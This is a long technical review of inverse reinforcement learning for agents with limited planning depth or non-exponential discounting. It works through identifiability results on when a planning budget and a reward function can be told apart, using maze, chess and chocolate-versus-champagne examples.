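In one example from Evans and colleagues, an agent chooses where to eat on three occasions and goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gives a 59 percent chance that the agent prefers the café, because it allows that the agent may give in to temptation when the doughnuts are close. The researchers also showed 120 people similar walks by an agent who had earlier favoured the café. When the agent ended up at the doughnut shop, these people too rated temptation as the best explanation.

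The 2015 model has no limit on look-ahead. The same researchers added short-sighted planners in a workshop paper later that year, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. Kumar (2016) summarized the work in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the research. According to Kumar, the paper shows that an observer who wrongly assumes optimal planning can make arbitrarily bad mistakes about preferences, and that one concise model can cover all the biases and limits the researchers considered.

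*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, sets out the method in full. Each agent has a utility function, a noise level, initial beliefs, a discount rate, a setting for whether it foresees its own changes of mind, and a whole number C, the number of steps it looks ahead. The posterior probability of a combination of these values is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of each observed action under that combination. This is the same calculation as in the two-exit example, with more unknowns. C is again fixed for each agent instead of changing from step to step.

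The textbook applies this to an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent believes the chance of champagne is 30 percent. Champagne is worth 20 to the agent, and the observer wants to know what chocolate is worth to it. The agent starts by choosing chocolate.

An agent that looks one round ahead compares the value of chocolate, c, with 0.3 × 20 = 6, so it takes the chocolate if c is above 6. An agent that looks T rounds ahead also considers that if it finds champagne, it can have it in every later round. Trying the unknown option first is worth 6T + 0.7(T − 1)c, and sticking with chocolate is worth Tc, so the agent sticks with chocolate only if c is greater than 6T / (0.3T + 0.7), which is about 9.2 for two rounds and 16.2 for ten.

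An observer who assumes that the agent plans for all ten rounds must therefore conclude that chocolate is worth more than 16.2, while one who allows for short look-ahead can accept a much lower value. With the textbook's prior probabilities, which give a look-ahead of one a 40 percent chance, the average estimate is about 15 instead of nearly 20. The textbook reports the same pattern. As the number of rounds grows, the observer who assumes optimal planning infers a higher value for chocolate. The other observer's estimate rises less, because it attributes part of the agent's lack of curiosity to a short look-ahead.

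In this example, the observer infers only the value of chocolate and the look-ahead, and takes the value of champagne, the agent's beliefs and the noise level as given. Limiting the unknowns reduces computation, because the observer has to work out the agent's plan for every combination of values on a grid. With 21 values for chocolate and six for the look-ahead, there are 126 combinations. Adding five noise levels and five discount rates would raise the number to 3,150. The L-IBM can handle many more reward parameters because it follows a gradient instead, but it returns only a single best answer.

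### Goals and randomly drawn search budgets

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a distribution over budgets, as the L-IBM does, but their agent draws from it less often. It draws a node budget each time it starts to plan, and it plans again only when its current partial plan runs out or something unexpected happens. This keeps the agent from forgetting its destination halfway there.

The number of nodes follows a negative binomial distribution with parameters r and q. After each node, the planner continues with probability q, and it stops once it has failed to continue r times. The researchers set r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average of about 38 nodes. With r greater than 1, medium budgets are the most likely, and very short and very long searches are rare. The search is also random. It tends to expand positions where the cost so far plus the estimated distance to the goal is low, and a separate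 parameter sets how strictly it does so.

To infer the agent's goal and partial plans, the observer starts with a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a possible goal and a partial plan towards it. The main experiments use ten hypotheses per goal. After each move, hypotheses that predicted the move gain weight and the others lose it. When a hypothetical plan runs out, the observer draws a new budget and runs the planner from that point. The total weight for each goal approximates its posterior probability, averaged over all the plans and budgets that might have led to the observed moves.

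This method saves computation in a different way from the L-IBM. The observer plans only as far ahead as the hypothetical agent would, so it does not have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. In the maze with keys and gems, the observer examined about 2,100 states per problem and took less than a second per step on average. The Boltzmann method, when it had not seen the walks in advance, worked through 250,000 states and took 154 seconds per step on average.

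In the L-IBM's terms, r and q together are η, and the researchers fix them beforehand, along with the search noise and the formula for estimating distances. To test how much these fixed values matter, they generated walks from agents with other parameters while the observer kept its original assumptions. Three quarters of the way through a walk in the maze with gems, the observer ranked the true goal first in 73 percent of cases when its assumptions were right, and in 53 percent when the agents had q = 0.8 and so searched only about eight nodes on average.

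The researchers attribute part of the drop to the walks themselves, since an agent that searches so little moves almost at random and would be hard for any observer to interpret. There was no such drop for agents that planned better than the observer assumed. Accuracy was 80 percent for optimal agents and 79 percent for walks by five human volunteers, whose real planning procedure nobody knew. An observer who only needs to infer the goal can evidently use a rough guess at the budget, at least when there are just three possible goals. The test does not show whether the walks contain enough information to estimate the budget as well.

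More recent work in robotics has widened the range of goals instead. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size, and infers a short computer program that describes the demonstrator's intent. The planner that scores each program has a limited computational budget, which the researchers set rather than infer. The method treats departures from the best plan as Boltzmann noise, both in the choice of strategy and in the movements that carry it out.

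The methods differ mainly in what they leave open:

| Method | Infers | Takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | value of each exit, distribution of budgets | form of the evaluation function, choice noise |
| Evans and colleagues | preferences, beliefs, discounting, choice noise | unlimited look-ahead |
| Textbook, chocolate example | value of chocolate, look-ahead | value of champagne, beliefs, choice noise |
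| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | goal, partial plans | distribution of budgets, search noise, distance estimate |
| Zandonati and colleagues | program describing the intent | computational budget |

The maze model has no separate parameter for the choice noise in the first row, so the size of the rewards reflects both how strong the agent's preferences are and how reliably it acts on them. If an agent chooses more reliably than the model predicts, the fitted rewards can be larger even if the agent's preferences are no stronger.

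### Choosing the range of budgets

A modeller fitting budgets has to decide which ones to consider, and a range that is too narrow excludes the true budget. If an agent looks ten steps ahead and the model stops at five, the estimates will tend to pile up at five, which is a useful warning sign. Raising the maximum makes the planner run longer. Leaving out intermediate values saves little time, because a planner with a budget of 20 passes through the smaller budgets anyway. Jacob and colleagues used budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the simulated agents in their maze experiment.

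Very small budgets need care because they can make an agent's choices random. In the two-exit example, an agent with β = 1 sees neither exit and picks one at random. If the observer adds this budget to the list, the posterior for the leading hypothesis falls from 0.67 to 0.44, because a random agent has a moderate probability of making any pair of choices.

Large budgets can distort the result too. Suppose the observer treats every budget from one to ten as equally likely. With two of these budgets (2 and 3), the agent sees only the blue exit in trial 1, and with seven (4 to 10), it sees both. The combined probability that orange is worth more and the agent sees only the blue exit in trial 1 is then just 0.37. A flat prior over β isn't neutral, because listing more large budgets changes the result even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. The L-IBM is less susceptible to this because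 it fits the distribution over β, but these two trials still could not determine how it should divide the probability between budgets of 2 and 3.

### One distribution per person or per group

A simple case shows roughly how much data it takes to estimate a separate distribution for each person. Suppose an observer already knows that orange is worth 3 and blue 1, and a person who looks either two or four steps ahead faces the layout of trial 1 repeatedly. If the person goes to blue half the time, the best estimate is that they draw a budget of two 62 percent of the time. With fifty choices, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 260 choices, or more if the rewards are also unknown.

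Jacob and colleagues pool data across people instead. Their language data come from games of about fifty rounds each. They fit one distribution for each difficulty level or for each of six levels of player skill. For chess, they fit one for each range of player ratings, range of opponent ratings, or time limit. These groupings suit questions about how planning changes with skill or time pressure.

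Because the L-IBM gives everyone the same reward function, pooling can also make a difference in taste look like a difference in planning. Suppose two people both look four steps ahead, one likes orange and the other likes blue, and both face the layout of trial 1. If the shared reward makes orange worth more, the model can explain the second person's walks to blue only as noise or as a budget of two. This matters little in chess, where nearly all players want to win. On a road network, where some drivers want a quick route and others a quiet one, it would be safer to let the rewards differ between people or to group people by their apparent preferences first.

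### Fitting jointly or in stages

A modeller can also fit the reward first, then hold it fixed and fit the budget. This is simpler than fitting both together and can take much less computation. A joint fit has to redo the planning every time the reward changes, because the planner's values depend on the reward. With the reward fixed, the modeller can run the planner once for each state and store the results.

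However, fitting the reward first requires an assumption about the budget, and a wrong assumption affects the second stage. Suppose the observer in the two-exit example first assumes a budget of four and can give the exits any values. Choosing each exit once then looks like indifference, so the best fit gives both exits the same value, say 2. In the second stage, the walk to blue in trial 1 has a probability of 0.881 under a budget of two, against 0.5 under a budget of four. The observer correctly concludes that the agent is short-sighted but never corrects the reward, and so misses the preference for orange.

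Jacob and colleagues fit the budgets jointly with the reward in mazes and with the listener model in language, but in chess they train the function that evaluates positions before fitting any budgets. Fitting in stages is easier to defend when the modeller has other evidence about the reward. If the observer had first watched the agent choose between exits that were both next to it, those choices would have revealed its preference whatever its budget, and the second stage could safely have treated the reward as known.

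## How a budget and a reward can explain the same behaviour

Two agents with different budgets and rewards can make every choice with the same probability. Suppose that in the two-exit layout the blue exit is two steps away and the orange exit is four. One agent values blue at 1 and orange at 3 but looks only two steps ahead. Another values blue at 1 and orange at 0 and looks four steps ahead. The first agent counts orange as 0 because it cannot see that far, and the second because it does not want orange. Both compare 1 with 0, so both go to blue with probability 0.731. An observer who watched a million runs could estimate this probability very precisely but would still have no evidence about which agent it was.

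The two agents behave alike in any layout where blue is at most two steps away and orange is at least three, so only other layouts can distinguish them. With both exits two steps away, for example, the first agent goes to orange 88 percent of the time and the second only 27 percent. The difference between the agents matters to a helper because, in the original layout, only the first would benefit from hearing about the orange exit.

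The L-IBM allows even more combinations, because it fits a distribution over budgets. Suppose that over many runs in the original layout, an agent goes to blue 60 percent of the time. The observer knows that blue is worth 1 and that the agent draws a budget of either two or four for each choice. Every row of this table then predicts 60 percent.

| Share of choices made with a budget of two | Value of orange |
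|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.6 |
| 50 percent | 1.1 |
| 70 percent | 1.9 |
| 79 percent | 3.0 |
| 82 percent | 6.8 |

A fit to these runs alone has no single best answer, because the observed choices are equally probable under every row. The result of a gradient method therefore depends on where it starts. Orange could be worth little more than half as much as blue, or nearly seven times as much.

### Moving the agent's plans into its reward

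A general construction produces such pairs in any environment. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. For each action that earns r and leads from s to s′, define

new reward = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The first two terms add up to the action's long-term value, and the last term is the same for every action in the state. A planner that looks only one step ahead and picks the action with the highest new reward therefore picks the action with the highest long-term value. It acts exactly like a full planner with the original reward.

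A chain has three states, A, B and C, with γ = 0.9. In A and B the agent can quit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or move on to the next state, which gives no reward. In C it collects a reward of 10 and the run ends. The value of C is 10, so the value of B is 9 and the value of A is 8.1.

| State and action | Original reward | 0.9 × value of next state | Value of current state | New reward |
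|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quit | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | −7.1 |
| A, move on | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| B, quit | 1 | 0 | 9 | −8 |
| B, move on | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C, collect | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With the original reward, an agent in A has to look three steps ahead to count the 10, and an agent with a smaller depth quits. With the new reward, an agent with a depth of one keeps walking. An observer who sees the agent walk from A to C can conclude either that it wants the prize and plans three steps ahead, or that it looks one step ahead, dislikes quitting and has no interest in the prize. If someone removed the prize and told the agent, an agent that wanted the prize would quit in A, while one that disliked quitting would walk on to an empty C. Reward substituted for planning depth in a similar way in MacGlashan and Littman's one-step model, whose inferred reward came to resemble the agent's value function.

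The term γV(s′) − V(s) is a case of reward shaping, which changes a reward function without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a full planner's best policy stays the same if V is replaced with any other function of the state. They also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change preserves the best policy in every environment.

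So with the new reward, a one-step planner and a full planner act alike, and so does a planner of any depth in between. When a planner adds up the new reward over h steps, each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the following step. As Kim and colleagues show for shaping terms in general, only the two ends remain. The total is the original reward over h steps, plus γ^h times the value of the state where the search stops, minus the value of the current state. This is the same as a search with a perfect evaluation function, which chooses correctly at any depth. (Kim and colleagues fix the shaping term in their own model at zero, so that the shared reward does not contain values of this kind.)

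The same cancellation lets a modeller move an imperfect evaluation function out of the planner and into the reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) compare the two placements in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. They show that, for many kinds of agent, every evaluation function has a reward function that leads to the same behaviour, but some reward functions have no equivalent evaluation function. This extra flexibility is useful for their aim of improving agents with little computing power. For an observer, the equivalence means that an apparent preference for certain positions may be a rough guess about what those positions lead to.

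An observer can also make the opposite mistake, as happened when one who assumed full planning undervalued a reward beyond the agent's cut-off. On the chain, an agent with a depth of two and the original reward quits in A but moves on if it starts in B. A full planner would do the same if the prize were worth 1.2 instead of 10. After discounting, that smaller prize would be worth 0.97 from A and 1.08 from B.

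### Agents that choose at random

The chain has no noise, but adding noise does not remove the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that get a bonus for acting unpredictably, as in the maximal causal entropy model. They prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, the reward

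R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

leads a full planner to exactly that policy. Here λ sets the size of the bonus, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that the action might lead to. The function v turns out to be the agent's value function, so the observer can choose the value of every state freely and still find a reward that fits.

Setting v to zero gives the simplest case, in which the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of its probability. In each state, the average reward and the bonus for unpredictability cancel out, so the future is worth zero from every state, and every planning depth leads to the same choice probabilities. With λ = 1, the agent that goes to blue with probability 0.731 earns −0.31 for going to blue and −1.31 for going to orange.

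A similar reward works for the Boltzmann model, in which the agent assumes it will choose the best action later. The modeller only has to raise the rewards in each state until the most likely action earns 0. Blue then earns 0 and orange −1. The most the agent can expect from any later state is also 0, so its depth again makes no difference.

Cao and colleagues explain this freedom by counting. In a maze with 100 positions and four possible moves in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four choice probabilities in each position add up to 1, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers. The remaining 100, one for each position, are undetermined even when the observer is right about the planner.

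They also argue that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume a short-sighted agent, because their formula for the probability of a trajectory amounts to giving every state the same value. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' description of the standard method, although the two sound like opposites. If the reward is the logarithm of the policy, a short-sighted agent and a fully planning one act the same way, so their behaviour can't be used to determine which of them the method has modelled.

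### Any planner and any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to be any procedure, not just a search of some depth. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. An observer therefore cannot infer what the agent wants from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that if a given planner can produce a policy, some reward function leads it to do so. For instance, an observer who assumes a depth of two can find a reward that perfectly fits any behaviour a two-step planner could show.

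The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation cannot help. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the ordinary ambiguity of rewards, most of which an observer could resolve by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. They also consider a helper that has to act without knowing the reward. Whatever the helper does, it would lose at least half as much as the worst possible helper under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

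Three of the pairs that fit any behaviour are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about a walk to the blue exit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing and walks to blue anyway |
| Greedy, takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for any other | The agent wants to take exactly the steps it takes |
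| Anti-greedy, takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for any other | The agent dislikes every step it takes and always chooses the worst |

The greedy planner has a depth of one, so the greedy pair is an extreme example of the trade-off between budget and reward. This pair also implies that the agent never makes a mistake, so a helper that accepted it would have nothing to correct.

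A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs, because they are among the simplest explanations that exist. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy. The program for the greedy pair, for example, needs only the policy, an instruction to reward whatever the policy does, and an instruction to choose the action with the highest reward.

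Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite. An agent that tries to reach the orange exit behaves just like one that wants to avoid it and gets every decision backwards, and describing the second agent takes only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity favours the wrong answer also requires the true explanation to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that this is true of people and give informal arguments for it. A realistic account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that centuries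 of trying have not produced a simple way to separate a person's wants from their errors.

The conjecture is plausible for people but not for simple artificial agents. A program for a simulated maze walker needs only a search routine, a search depth and the values of the exits. The shortest description of the walker's greedy pair may well be that same program plus an instruction to reward whatever the search chooses. The true pair would then have a slightly shorter description, although the difference would depend on the programming language.

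Even for simple agents, a preference for simple rewards can favour the wrong budget. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard method that penalizes reward functions in proportion to the total size of their rewards. For the two agents that go to blue with probability 0.731, that total is 4 if orange is worth 3 and 1 if orange is worth 0. The penalty therefore favours the agent that looks four steps ahead and does not want orange, whichever agent produced the behaviour.

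### How much a restricted planner helps

In practice, modellers consider only some of the possible planners. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the common response to ambiguous rewards as adding assumptions until only one reward fits the data. The L-IBM restricts the planner to a search whose stopping point can vary, which excludes two of the degenerate pairs. If the reward is 0 for everything, the search chooses at random, so it cannot reproduce a purposeful walk. The model also makes better actions more likely, so it cannot describe an agent that prefers the worst ones.

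The greedy pair is harder to exclude, because a depth of one is a normal setting for a search. The maze experiment of Jacob and colleagues excludes it by restricting the reward to five numbers, one for each exit, which cannot reward every step that an agent happens to take in every maze. If the reward could instead take any value for each action in each position, restricting the planner to searches would not reveal a single agent's depth, because the rewards built from the logarithm of the policy fit equally well at every depth.

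Many realistic reward functions lie between these extremes. The three walks to the blue and orange stars rule out full planning only if the agent cares about nothing but the stars. Suppose orange is worth 3, blue is worth 2, and the agent loses 0.2 at every junction it passes. The route to orange has two junctions in the second maze and eight in the third, and the route to blue has one in both. For a full planner, orange is then worth 2.6 and blue 1.8 in the second maze, while orange is worth 1.4 and blue 1.8 in the third, so it makes the same walks as the agent with a limited search. Adding a dislike of junctions to the reward therefore makes the walks ambiguous again, and this dislike is plausible because some people do find junctions tiring.

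Observing several agents with the same reward function can reveal more than observing one. Yao and colleagues tested this with simulated experts that had the same reward but different discount factors, which the observer did not know. Each additional expert adds an equation for every action in every state but only one unknown for every state, so fewer combinations of reward function and discount factors fit the behaviour. In a small task with two experts, they tried pairs of discount factors across the whole range in steps of 0.01. For every pair, some reward function reproduced both experts' behaviour exactly, but about 40 percent of these reward functions generalized badly to new tasks. With three experts, in this task and two others, a reward function could fit only if the discount factors were the true ones.

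This is encouraging for the L-IBM, which also assumes a shared reward and agents that plan differently. But the test used discount factors instead of cut-offs, and it gave the observer the experts' exact choice probabilities. An observer who has to estimate these probabilities can require only an approximate match, and Yao and colleagues note that this lets more combinations fit. On the small task, one of their algorithms correctly ranked the three experts by short-sightedness but did not recover their exact discount factors.

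Jacob and colleagues test their model by simulation but do not prove when its answer is unique. In their mazes, the model recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, and they attribute its remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards. The two-exit example shows how this can happen, since an observer can be certain that an agent looks two steps ahead and still know nothing about the value of an exit that is always further away than that. Kim and colleagues interpret the rewards their model infers more cautiously, as descriptions of a person within one environment rather than that person's true reward function, and do not apply them to environments that work differently.

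### When the observer already knows the depth

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask how much an observer can learn about the reward if the agent does not discount by a constant factor. In their model, a reward t steps away can have any weight d(t) between 0 and 1, as long as an immediate reward has weight 1. This covers hyperbolic discounting and what they call bounded planning, in which rewards have full weight up to step n and none afterwards. Bounded planning is the same as a cut-off at depth n + 1 with no evaluation function.

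Agents of this kind can change their minds partway through a plan, and Skalse and Abate classify them by how they handle this. In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits, one step after that, are worth 30. The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it prefers to go home. A resolute agent keeps to its first plan and exercises. A naïve agent, which makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change it, buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and never buys the membership. A planner that searches to a fixed depth, makes one move and then searches again is naïve in this sense.

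The proofs assume that the observer knows the agent's exact choice probabilities, how the environment works, how noisy the agent is and how it weights future rewards. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every run ends within a fixed number of steps.

Even so, the reward is not unique. Skalse and Abate prove that how much better one action is than another in the same state can be inferred from a naïve agent's behaviour, but one number per state remains undetermined, as in Cao and colleagues' result. This is fairly harmless with ordinary discounting and full planning, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour have the same best policy, but with other kinds of discounting their best policies can differ.

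Skalse and Abate make this precise for any two ways of weighting the future that differ within the longest possible run. In some environment, every reward function can be replaced by another that produces the same behaviour under the first weighting but different behaviour under the second. In the two-exit example, an agent that values orange at 3 and one that values it at 0 act alike with a depth of two but differently with a depth of four. So an observer who knows that an agent looks two steps ahead may still be unable to predict what it would do if it looked four steps ahead.

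A second theorem applies to almost every environment, but only if the two weightings give the next step different weights. A planner with a depth of two or more gives the next step full weight, while a discount factor of 0.9 gives it a weight of 0.9, so the theorem applies. A helper that watches a short-sighted agent, infers a reward and then plans ahead on the agent's behalf with a discount of 0.9 could therefore choose the wrong policy in nearly any environment. Two cut-offs with depths of at least two both give the next step full weight, so only the first theorem applies to them, and it guarantees the problem in some environments but not in most.

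These results show that the reward can be ambiguous even when the observer knows the depth, so they do not show that an unknown depth trades off with the reward. The rival reward functions can assign any value to any step, so a modeller who allows only one number per exit may have excluded them.

The theorems also do not cover planners with an evaluation function, although such a function can make an agent's behaviour more informative. Suppose the agent that looks two steps ahead halves the value of an exit for each step beyond its range. It then values an orange exit worth 3 at 0.75 when the exit is four steps away, and goes to blue 56 percent of the time. An observer who knows the depth and the halving rule can work out what orange is worth from how often the agent goes to blue, which was impossible when the agent ignored everything beyond its range. An observer who does not know the depth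 faces the same trade-off between depth and reward as before, because an agent that looks four steps ahead and values orange at 0.75 also goes to blue 56 percent of the time.

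## Data and assumptions that tell the two apart

To tell a small planning budget from a different reward, a modeller needs either more varied observations or stronger assumptions about the agent. Varying the difficulty of the search is a good first step because it requires the fewest assumptions about what the agent wants.

### Changing how hard the reward is to find

An agent that looks only two steps ahead and an agent that does not want orange behave alike when the orange exit is four steps away, but differently when it is moved so that both exits are two steps away. The short-sighted agent then goes to orange with probability 0.881, and the other agent with probability 0.269. Each walk to orange therefore makes the short-sighted explanation about 3.3 times more likely relative to the other. If the short-sighted explanation is right, about six choices will typically favour it by 100 to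 1.

Economists estimate discount factors in a similar way, by looking for something that changes what a choice brings later but not what it brings now. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, mention research on game consoles, where the expected quality of future releases affects the value of owning a console later but not today. The more buyers respond to those expectations, the more they must care about the future.

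Abbring and Daljord prove that, if values very close to 1 are excluded, such variation narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to a single one. In a simplified example, a change adds a gain of 1 one step after an action and a loss of 1 two steps after it, so the action's value changes by γ − γ², where γ is the discount factor. If the agent's choices show that the value rose by 0.21, γ could be either 0.3 or 0.7.

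The same change can be ambiguous if the planner has a cut-off. A planner with a depth of one ignores both the gain and the loss, and one with a depth of three or more counts both, so neither responds. A single gain would be more informative, because the observer could delay it one step at a time and see where the agent stops responding.

Some features of planning are hard to separate even with this kind of variation. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study people who discount everything after the present by an extra factor, in addition to the ordinary discount for each step. In simulations, it was easy to estimate the product of the two discounts precisely but hard to estimate each one separately, because they affect most choices in nearly the same way. The researchers suggest looking instead for preference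 reversals, such as a switch from a smaller, sooner reward to a larger, later one when both are delayed by the same amount. A planning cut-off could produce the opposite switch, from the larger reward to the smaller one.

All of this assumes that changing the difficulty doesn't change the agent's reward or budget. An agent that dislikes junctions gets less reward from a maze with more side passages, and a person who notices that a maze is hard may think for longer. Moving an exit can change the difficulty without adding junctions, but an agent that dislikes walking would prefer the exit more if it were closer.

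### Using a reward that is already known

If the observer knows the reward, they only have to infer the planner from the behaviour. The rules of a task sometimes supply the reward, as in chess, where Rawat and Rust give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In the two-exit layout, if the observer knows that orange is worth 3, the only explanation for an agent going to blue 60 percent of the time is that it has a budget of two for 79 percent of its choices.

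That figure still depends on how noisy the agent's choices are. It assumes β_temp = 1, and the same behaviour implies 94 percent if β_temp = 0.5 and 67 percent if β_temp = 2. Placing both exits two steps away would make it possible to estimate β_temp separately, because the budget has no effect at that distance. The agent would go to orange 73 percent of the time if β_temp = 0.5, 88 percent if β_temp = 1, and 98 percent if β_temp = 2.

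When no rule specifies the reward, the observer may be able to measure it in a situation that requires no planning. Abbring and Daljord describe such an argument from research on mobile-phone plans. In the last period, customers have no future to consider, so their choices depend only on what they want. Once the observer knows what customers want, their choices in the period before show how much they care about the future.

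The official reward may differ from what the agent wants. For example, a chess player may prefer an exciting game to a safe draw. The volunteers in Huys and colleagues' experiment played for known amounts of money, but they weighed large losses more heavily than the large gain. An observer who treated the money as their reward would have attributed all their caution to how they planned.

### Observing several agents with the same reward

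Several agents that want the same thing but plan differently can reveal more than any one of them. Cao and colleagues prove this for two agents that plan fully, choose with some noise and have different, known discount factors. The rewards calculated from each agent's choices must be equal. In a maze with 100 positions and four moves in each, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values, one for each agent in each position. If enough of the equations are independent, only one reward fits, apart from a constant added to every reward, which never affects choices. Observing the agents in two sufficiently different environments has the same effect.

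*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the reward can be recovered, which a modeller can run before observing any choices. The test uses the rank of the system of equations, which is the number of independent equations. For two agents in an environment with |S| states, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. In a simulated grid with 100 positions, two agents that differed only in their discount factors met this condition, and the researchers recovered the reward.

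They also prove that no number of agents is enough if part of the situation changes on its own, as the weather does. An agent that likes rain behaves exactly like one that doesn't care about it, because neither can affect the weather. This ambiguity can be harmless. In a grid with changing wind, Rolland and colleagues inferred the wrong reward from four agents, but it still led to the best policy when the wind followed a new pattern.

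### When the discount factors are unknown

Observers rarely know real agents' discount factors, so Yao and colleagues infer them together with the experts' shared reward, which depends only on the state an expert reaches.

Any wrong discount factor can fit the behaviour of a single expert. If the true discount is γ* and the observer assumes γ, the reward r(s) + (γ* − γ)V(s) leads to the same behaviour, where V is the expert's value function. An observer who assumes too low a discount adds part of each state's future value to its reward. With several experts, one reward has to correct for every wrong discount, and each expert may need a different correction.

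The equations make this precise. For expert k, state s and action a,

λ log π_k(a | s) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′) + γ_k v_k(s′)] − v_k(s).

Here T is the probability of reaching state s′, v_k is the expert's value function, and λ sets the amount of noise. Once the observer has guessed the discount factors, the equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values. With K experts, |A| actions and |S| states, there are K|A||S| equations and (K + 1)|S| unknowns.

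Yao and colleagues write the whole system as Φx = b, where x contains the unknowns, Φ their coefficients and b the left-hand sides. They compare the rank of Φ with the rank of (Φ | b), which is Φ with b added as an extra column:

- If rank(Φ | b) is greater than rank(Φ), the equations contradict each other, so no reward fits the guessed discounts.
- If both ranks equal (K + 1)|S| − 1, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant. It may still be the wrong reward, because wrong discounts can also pass this test.

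#### Why the obvious extensions fail

The toy domain, the smallest of the three tasks, shows what goes wrong when a standard method is also used to choose the discounts. An agent can go straight to a final state worth 10, with a 95 percent chance of success at each attempt. It can also get there through a state worth 6, which it reaches 90 percent of the time, or through a state worth 7, which it reaches 60 percent of the time. Agents with discounts below about 0.43 go straight to the final state, those between 0.43 and 0.88 go through the state worth 6, and those above 0.88 go through the state worth 7.

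One standard method for experts that always take the best action is to find a reward that makes each chosen action better than the next best by as much as possible. When Yao and colleagues used this method to estimate the discounts too, they got discounts of 0, 1 and 1 for the three experts and a reward only in the final state. With a discount of 1, arrival time doesn't affect a route's value, so all three routes are worth the same. The two patient experts' behaviour is then technically optimal, but the model can't explain why they differ.

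Another standard method, for experts with noisy choices, maximizes the likelihood of their actions but multiplies each action's log-probability by the discount once for every step that came before it. Log-probabilities are negative, so giving later actions less weight by lowering an expert's estimated discount can improve the score even if the model already reproduces the expert perfectly. Jacob and colleagues avoid this problem in the L-IBM by giving every action the same weight.

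#### Two algorithms and their results

Yao and colleagues' two algorithms search for the discounts in an outer loop and for the reward in an inner loop. The outer loop uses Bayesian optimization, which picks each new guess based on how well earlier guesses did. For experts that always take the best action, the inner loop first finds the states where the experts' choices can be told apart. It then picks the reward that maximizes the smallest advantage of a chosen action in those states, so that the algorithm can't treat different experts as tied. For noisy experts, the inner loop searches for a reward that makes simulated agents visit each state as often as the experts do, and rejects the discounts if the match is not close enough.

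In a grid search using the rank condition, only the true discounts fitted three experts, but every pair of different discounts fitted two experts in the toy domain.

The generalization error measures how much a wrong pair matters. The best policy for each pair's reward is computed in 100 randomly altered versions of the task, and the error is the average share of the achievable true reward that the policy misses. Roughly 40 percent of the rewards generalized badly, with errors above 0.5.

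Both algorithms ranked the experts correctly from least to most patient in every task, but did not recover the exact discounts. The table gives two examples from the algorithm for noisy experts. In the cliff task, the agent can take a risky route along an edge to reach a large reward.

| Task | True discounts | Estimated discounts | Generalization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy domain | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 0.21 |
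| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0.00 |

Because the algorithm accepts an approximate match, some of the errors are large. It estimated a discount of 0.82 for an expert whose true discount is 0.5. That expert gives a reward four steps away about 6 percent of its full weight, while the estimate implies 45 percent. The estimates are therefore more reliable for ranking the experts than for measuring their discounts.

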